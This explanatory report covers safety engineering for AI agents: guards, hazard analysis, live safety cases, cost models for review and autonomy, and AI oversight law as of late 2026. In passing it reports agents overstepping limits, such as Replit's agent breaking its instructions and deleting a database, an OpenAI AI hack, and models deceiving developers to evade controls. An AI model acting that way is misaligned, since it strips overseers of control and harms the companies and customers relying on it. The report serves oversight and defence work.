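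Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend a *guard*, a simpler component that engineers fully understand and that can overrule the AI. Suppose a self-driving car's main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The guard detects only an obstruction and brakes. It needs no information about how the main system reached its decision.

But a guard has to detect the situation it guards against. A guard that keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area needs only the vehicle's position, but one that keeps sensitive details out of emails may need another AI model, which is just as opaque as the first. External limits are therefore most dependable for things ordinary software can measure, such as the number of servers changed or the amount of money spent.

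Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, also want authorisation kept outside the model, with refusal as the default when an instruction's origin is unclear. They add that safety checks have to cover whole sequences of actions as well as single steps.

### Variation and replacement

The assumption that machines vary little matters most for FRAM, and Carlucci and colleagues had to drop it. It matters less for STPA, where the analyst asks whether a command could be unsafe, not how often the agent will give it. The fix for FRAM is to treat the agent more like a human worker and measure how much its behaviour varies. It takes about 600 runs to detect something the agent does once in 200. Most companies will get that many runs only from real use, so they have to keep measuring after deployment.

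Replacing the model can immediately invalidate a hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an aircraft accident with a similar cause. In 1989 the left engine of a Boeing 737-400 broke and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots believed that cabin air came from the right engine, as it had in earlier versions of the 737, so they shut down the right engine, which was working. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died.

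A company that rents its model may not know when to repeat the analysis. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that suppliers can change a model without telling the businesses that rely on it. If the supplier allows it, a company can stay on a fixed version until it has checked the next one.

The shop's losses and hazards stay the same when the model changes, but any limit that relied on the old model's speed or abilities needs to be checked again. Suppose the new model patches 16 servers a minute instead of four. Without a limit on batch size, a bad patch would reach 480 servers before the 30-minute alarm, compared with 120 under the old model. With batches of 10 and a working health check, it would still reach only 10. Limits on effects therefore reduce the work of repeating the analysis, but they don't remove it,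 because a more capable model may exploit a permission that its predecessor had but never used.

### Agents that supervise agents

An analyst can model a supervising agent as a controller and ask when its approvals would be unsafe. Rismani and colleagues also modelled the software that sets insulin doses as a controller.

Feedback is the harder problem, because an engineer who reads only a supervising agent's summaries will have false beliefs about the servers whenever the summaries are wrong. If hardly any actions reach a person, as in OpenAI's illustration of its reviewing agent, the diagram will still show an engineer at the top with the authority to stop everything, but the engineer will seldom have a reason to use that authority.

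Carlucci and colleagues propose continually measuring whether the safeguards work. They suggest tracking how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the signs of weakening controls described earlier. A company's published safety framework can show that a control exists, but not that it still works. Because some of these measurements would help an attacker, the researchers propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

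All of these methods assume that no part of the system is working against the analysis. If any part were, analysts would need other evidence.

### Whether AI needs new methods

Researchers disagree about how much of this calls for new methods. Carlucci and colleagues report that STECA and STPA "required little adaptation" for their coding agent, and Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA "readily apply" to AI with a few changes. Bloomfield and Rushby, however, put new hazard analysis methods first on their research agenda.

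Rismani and colleagues are mostly judging different systems from Bloomfield and Rushby. The three systems they studied all had specific functions. Bloomfield and Rushby also think hazard analysis is feasible for such systems, because an analyst can predict the hazards from the function and the setting. To do this, they suggest imagining a careless or malicious person in the same job. Microsoft could have used this method on Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Users taught it to make racist remarks within a day of its release.

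Bloomfield and Rushby are mainly concerned with general-purpose AI, where an analyst would have to consider every function and every setting. A coding agent falls between general-purpose AI and AI with a specific function. They count software generation as a specific function, but the agent that Carlucci and colleagues studied could also change the company's infrastructure, so its possible effects are much wider than those of generating software.

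The two sides also set different standards. Carlucci and colleagues asked whether the methods find plausible hazards that tests of the model would miss, and they call their results exploratory. Bloomfield and Rushby want enough confidence in the analysis to support a claim that serious failures will be rarer than a stated rate. A method can find such hazards and still fall far short of providing that confidence.

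Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which STPA revealed unrecognised hazards in a system that monitors drug prescriptions and in one that recognises faces for the police and courts. They do not call for engineers to discard the method. One modest change they propose is to add new guide words to methods such as HAZOP.

A company whose agent has a defined job therefore has little reason to wait for a new method. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list the hazards of uses it doesn't know about, so the companies that deploy the model have to do much of the analysis. Those companies could also help settle the dispute by keeping their hazard lists and later comparing them with their incidents. The comparison would show what share of real failures they had identified in advance with existing methods.

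### Safety cases that change during operation

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In the shop's safety case, the claim might be that a faulty patch will never stop payments on more than 10 servers. The argument would be that the agent works in batches of 10, with a health check after each batch. The evidence would include tests showing that the check catches 99% of faults.

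For a conventional machine, a safety case stays largely valid until somebody changes the design. Lee and colleagues argue that this isn't true for AI, because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and because suppliers update models. They want safety claims linked to live measurements. *ACCESS* (2024) describes an engineering method for safety-critical systems that does this. Engineers choose which parts of the case depend on data from operation, and software checks those parts continuously. The software may only report whether the case still holds and must not take control of the system, so the company has to decide in advance who will act on a bad report.

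For the shop, any of these events could trigger an update:

- The supplier replaces the model, or the company gives the agent a new tool or permission.
- The payment alarm takes more than 30 minutes to sound in a test.
- The health check misses more deliberately planted faults than the safety case allows.
- An accident or near miss happens in a way the analysis did not list.

The company has to choose the thresholds carefully. Suppose it plants 20 faults a month to test whether the health check still catches 99% of them. If it reopens the safety case after a single miss, it will hold a needless review in about 18% of months. If it waits for two misses in the same month, that falls to under 2%. But if the check now catches only 90% of faults, the company will notice the drop in only 61% of months under the two-miss rule, compared with 88% under the one-miss rule. The one-miss rule is probably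 better for the company, because an unnecessary review does much less harm than an undetected failure of its main safeguard.

Some engineers doubt that a safety case for such a system can ever be complete. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an objection by Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety researcher. He argues that the case can't be a strict deduction because nobody can fully predict the world in which the car drives. They reply that it can be, provided it records each uncertainty as something to monitor or a risk to accept. This works for gaps that analysts know about, but an unlisted near miss may be the first sign of one they don't, which is why it is on the shop's list of triggers.

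### Language models as hazard analysts

Repeating an analysis every few months takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do some of the work. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) judged ChatGPT inadequate at STPA on its own, but suggested that experts working closely with it might do better than experts alone.

Models can list hazards quickly. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. It listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under $2. With human supervision, the researchers then merged these into 50 distinct ones. Some were useful and easy to overlook, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, were missing features and would not count as hazards by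 Leveson and Thomas's definition. An expert who spent two minutes on each of the original 1,159 items would need about 39 hours to read the list.

It is less clear how much of an expert's analysis a model can reproduce. *FMEA Builder* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that models correctly generated over half of the key content of an FMEA for industrial equipment. In *Beyond Words* (2024), human experts were more accurate than five models at analysing risks in mission-critical work. The models found a larger share of the known risks, though that difference could be due to chance. They also added risks missing from the reference answers, which the experts never did.

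The largest test gave much less encouraging results on rating risks. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on cases from a set of 3,000 that certified engineers had analysed. The cases all concern cars that apply power when they should not. Under the industry's safety standard, engineers rate how often a situation arises, how severe the injuries would be, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. A table then converts the three ratings into a required safety level.

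The models usually identified the people at risk. But their accounts of how the fault would lead to danger scored at most 0.20 out of 1 for agreement with the engineers' accounts, often because they left out important details of the situation. The best score for the safety level was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights every level equally. Of the three ratings, the models did worst at judging whether people could avoid harm, which is also central to judging whether anyone could stop an AI agent in time.

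The most serious errors were real risks that the models rated as needing no special safety measures. The models made this error for 14.9% of real risks, and for 41.0% when the researchers asked them to write out their reasoning first. Yet most of the models assigned safety levels more accurately with written reasoning. A likely explanation is that "no special measures" was a very common correct answer and the models began to give it more often. A company that chose between the two settings by accuracy alone could end up with the one in which the models miss more real risks. Newer models have since replaced the nine tested and may do better.

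*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes AI tools that cite safety standards that do not exist and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". The paper's remedy is a tool in which ordinary software creates an entry for each way each command could be unsafe, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. No entry stays empty, but the model, like a human analyst, still has to identify the dangerous situations. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

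Asking a model the same question several times finds more hazards but also adds more false ones. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), the share of correct answers in an STPA task fell steadily as the number of queries grew. A separate round of queries to check the answers removed many of the false ones. If the checking model is closely related to the model that listed the hazards, or to the agent under analysis, it may overlook the same hazards.

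Language models can therefore draft an analysis quickly enough to keep up with deployment, but they can't yet do the same when deciding which hazards a company can safely ignore. When a company replaces its agent's model, it could have a language model redraft the analysis and mark the changes, so that the experts spend their time on the new entries. They would still need to reread some of the old entries, because a hazard they once dismissed as beyond the agent's abilities may have become possible.

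## Deciding how much autonomy to allow

Once a hazard analysis has shown how an agent could cause harm, someone has to decide how much the agent may do before a person reviews its work. The simplest rule is to choose the level of autonomy whose savings exceed its expected extra harm by the most.

### Adding autonomy until it stops paying

Srivastava and Sah, whose loss formula multiplies the failure rate, the propagation probability and the severity, turn this rule into a condition. The total cost of a decision is the cost of running the system, plus the cost of human oversight, plus the expected loss. More automation lowers the first two and raises the third. The cheapest level is the one where:

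*saving from a little more autonomy = expected harm that it adds*

Below the best level of autonomy, the company's extra oversight costs more than the harm it prevents, and above it, the extra harm exceeds the savings on oversight. The best level is lower when errors are more frequent or severe, when extra automation lets many more of them through, and when review is cheap.

The proof assumes that each step of automation adds at least as much harm as the step before and saves no more money than it did. This may not hold for real reviewers. If hurried reviewers cost nearly as much as careful ones and miss most errors, partial automation could have the highest total cost. A company is safer comparing the total cost of each option it has.

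Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each error does $2,000 of harm. Review costs $1 an action and catches 80% of errors.

| Error rate | Daily cost without review | Daily cost with review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (10 errors a day) | $20,000 | $10,000 for review + $4,000 of harm = $14,000 |
| 0.05% (5 errors a day) | $10,000 | $10,000 for review + $2,000 of harm = $12,000 |

Review saves $6,000 a day at the higher error rate and wastes $2,000 a day at the lower one. The two options cost the same at one error in 1,600 actions. A company that followed the rule would stop reviewing once its agent made errors less often than that.

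The errors that reviewers catch show the company how often its agent fails, and the table doesn't account for losing that information if the company stops reviewing entirely. Srivastava and Sah note that measuring the failure rate takes either test data with known error rates or a log of near misses, the failures that someone caught before they took effect. The company could keep checking 500 random actions a day for $500. At an error rate of 0.05%, the reviewers would find about six errors a month, or about twelve if a new model doubled the rate.

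The company could also review only the riskiest actions. Kasneci and Kasneci propose automating low-risk actions, showing a person the evidence and asking them to confirm medium-risk ones, and verifying high-risk ones through an independent channel. They have not measured the effect of this proposal. In the example, suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 daily actions account for 60% of the errors. At the lower error rate, reviewing only those would bring the daily cost to $6,200, well below the cost of reviewing everything or nothing. But the company has to know which actions are risky, and the electricity supplier's wrong disconnections looked like all the others.

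### A rare loss that reverses the answer

Now suppose that each action also has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a $100 million loss, perhaps by destroying the company's customer records. This adds $10 to the expected cost of each action, or $100,000 a day. At the lower error rate, the expected daily cost without review rises to $110,000. If review also catches 80% of the disasters, the expected daily cost with review is $32,000, so review is again cheaper.

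Review would be worth its cost even if reviewers were much worse at spotting disasters than ordinary errors. Before counting disasters, review loses $2,000 a day, so it would break even by preventing 2% of them. In Anthropic's test, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If approval fatigue meant that reviewers caught only that share of both errors and disasters, review would still save about $5,000 a day net.

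The company's accounts would probably not show any of this. At 10,000 actions a day, a one-in-ten-million event happens about once in 1,000 days, so a year has a 69% chance of passing without one. A manager who ended review would save $730,000 in such a year and have a clean record to justify the decision.

### What a clean record can prove

If an event has probability *p* on each action, and the actions are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is close to *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* actions without the event, the company can therefore be 95% confident that:

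*p < 3/n (approximately)*

To show that disasters happen less than once in ten million actions, the company needs 30 million actions without one. At 10,000 a day, that takes 3,000 days, or more than eight years. After one year without a disaster, the company can conclude only that the rate is below about one in 1.2 million, so the expected loss could still be as high as about $820,000 a day.

The company would also replace its model many times in eight years, and old models' records are weak evidence about a new one. A hundred companies using the same model for similar work could collect 30 million actions in a month. However, they would all have to search their logs for the same events, and a month of data would not include faults that appear only at the end of a financial year or after a later update.

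The company can decide whether to keep review without knowing the exact rate of disasters. If review catches 80% of them, it is worthwhile whenever they happen more often than once in 400 million actions. The company would need about 330 years without a disaster to show that they are rarer than that. To justify dropping review, it would therefore need other evidence, such as proof that the agent cannot reach the customer records.

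### Rules for rare disasters

Even a company that knew the rate might reach the wrong decision by minimising its own costs. If a loss of $20 million would bankrupt it, its shareholders bear only a fifth of a $100 million loss, and customers and creditors bear the rest. Other industries that face rare disasters have developed rules that do not depend only on expected cost.

Aviation regulators use fixed risk targets. For example, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The best argument for a fixed target is that passengers cannot negotiate over the risk they run, and the target stops an airline from risking their lives to save money. The main objection to using one for AI is that nobody can show that a learned model meets such a target, so a company might write down a number that looks acceptable.

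A target set per action also allows more disasters per year as use grows. At one disaster per billion actions, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would cause one every 274 years on average, but a thousand such agents would together cause one every 100 days. A target for AI agents should therefore limit disasters per year across all copies.

British workplace law instead requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer has to pay for a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In the example, the disasters that get past review still cost an expected $20,000 a day. A safeguard that prevented them all for $25,000 a day would fail the cost-minimising test, but the British rule would probably require the company to buy it, since $25,000 is not grossly disproportionate to $20,000.

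An advantage of this rule is that companies must do more as safeguards become cheaper, whereas a company that has met a fixed target can stop improving. Its weakness is that the company usually estimates how much risk a precaution would remove, and benefits from a low estimate. The rule could also permit a very dangerous activity if every precaution were expensive, so British regulators combine it with an upper limit on tolerable risk.

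A precautionary rule would forbid an agent to take irreversible actions until there is good evidence that it takes them safely, because a company can grant a permission later but cannot recover what it lost by granting one too early. But waiting can also do irreversible harm. If the online shop refuses to let an agent install security patches, attackers may steal customers' data through the unpatched flaw. Precaution is easiest to defend when people can do the work in the meantime.

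The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in the 1980s that societies often do better by improving their ability to recover than by trying to prevent every danger. A tested backup can help even when a failure has a cause that no analyst listed. If backups reduced the $100 million loss to $1 million, disasters would add only $1,000 a day, and the agent could again work without review, which would cost $11,000 a day compared with $12,200 with review.

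But backups can't bring back someone who has died or make leaked data secret again, and recovery can't start until somebody notices the damage. Backups also have to be kept where the agent can't access them, and PocketOS's weren't.

These rules suit different kinds of loss. Minimising cost works for frequent errors that the company itself pays for, because it can measure them. For a rare loss that money can repair, investing in recovery is the most dependable choice because the company doesn't need to know how often the loss will occur. If the harm would be irreversible and fall on outsiders, a yearly limit or a precautionary ban protects them in a way that the company's own cost calculations do not.

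### Controls and the quantities they change

Whichever rule a company adopts, it has to enforce the decision by limiting what the agent can do. Reid and colleagues describe the *harness*, the software that turns a model's output into actions, as a place for approval checkpoints. A limit in the harness still applies if the model violates its instructions, as Replit's agent did.

| Control | Quantity it changes | Evidence of effect |
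|---|---|---|
| Review before an action | Propagation probability | In Anthropic's test, software blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people refused 13.6% |
| Staged release | Scale | Mixed: it would have limited CrowdStrike's crashes, but OpenAI's trial did not reveal ChatGPT's flattery |
| Rate limit | Speed | Mainly arithmetic |
| Spending and permission limits | Largest possible loss, and which losses are possible | Doshi and colleagues' rules stopped leaks in a mathematical model of an agent |
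| Reversible actions | Severity | Lemkin recovered his database |
| Automatic halt | Time to stop | Mixed results from market circuit breakers |
| Diversity of models | Correlation between failures | Small: in one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% |

Staged release works best against a fault that is common but takes time to notice. Suppose an update makes 5% of the agent's actions wrong and complaints arrive a day later. Giving the new version all the work would lead to 500 errors and $1 million of harm by then, while giving it 1% of the work would lead to five errors and $10,000 of harm. Rare faults are harder to catch this way. The first stage would handle only 100 actions a day, so the company would have to wait 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one action in 1,000.

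An automatic halt could stop the same faulty update sooner if software can recognise the errors as they happen. An agent that normally makes ten errors a day would exceed 20 by chance about once in 630 days, so a halt at the 21st error would seldom interrupt good work. The faulty update would trigger the halt in about an hour. The threshold has to rise with the volume of work, or a busy day will trigger it too.

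A rate limit slows good work as much as bad. A limit on spending or on the number of actions caps the loss, however late anyone notices the problem, but it must cover all copies of the agent together, because a thousand agents with a limit of $10,000 each can still spend $10 million. Permission limits can do more, by making a disaster impossible instead of rare. If the agent in the example had no access to customer records or to any tool for changing the agent's permissions, the company would not need to estimate how often it might delete those records.

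Making actions reversible helps only if someone finds the mistake while it can still be undone. Many systems keep deleted files for about 30 days. Anthropic took more than twice that long to discover the false police tip, and a similar delay after a deletion would leave nothing to restore. The company should base the retention period on how long it takes to detect errors.

Using several different models is probably the lowest priority of these controls, because each extra model needs its own tests and hazard analysis. It deserves higher priority if the company has tested two models and found that they make different mistakes.

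All of these controls apply to a company's own agents. A company can also limit what it accepts from outside, for example by holding any request from another firm's agent that would change more than ten accounts.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct legal rule on human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people responsible must be able to:

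- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last requirement includes the condition that made it safe to let any seaman abort a carrier landing. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

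Article 14 sets no maximum time for stopping a system and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could install a stop button, train its staff about automation bias, and still detect very few mistakes. Planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch would be a better test of compliance than checking that the button exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that oversight adds to the Act's other requirements, such as risk management, record keeping, accuracy and robustness.

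These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses named in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

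California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first US law on frontier AI safety, and as milder than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. By default, these developers must also send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

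The law does not limit what an agent may do without approval, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The $100 million loss in the example is a tenth of the financial threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most incidents count only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk comes about. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

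*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack by OpenAI's AI, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. A broader definition would shorten only part of the delay, because the law's 15-day reporting limit starts when the developer discovers the incident. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit would have cut about two weeks from the time OpenAI took to report the breach, but would not have reduced the time it took to find it.

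California's attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that break the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). In November the attorney general sued OpenAI over what he called deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). A day later, the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, which the governor presented as strengthening its rules (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

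Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they access systems in unintended ways, an internal team checks those controls, an external auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three.

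The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines also do not set a required level of performance for the controls. An auditor could fill part of that gap by measuring how long a company takes to detect and stop a failure planted as a test.

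SB 53 and the accord concern the companies that develop the most advanced models. The electricity supplier only uses an agent, so neither would set how many disconnections to allow before a person checks them. The EU's rules could apply to a supplier in the EU from December 2027 if its system counts as high-risk, but the supplier would still choose the number.
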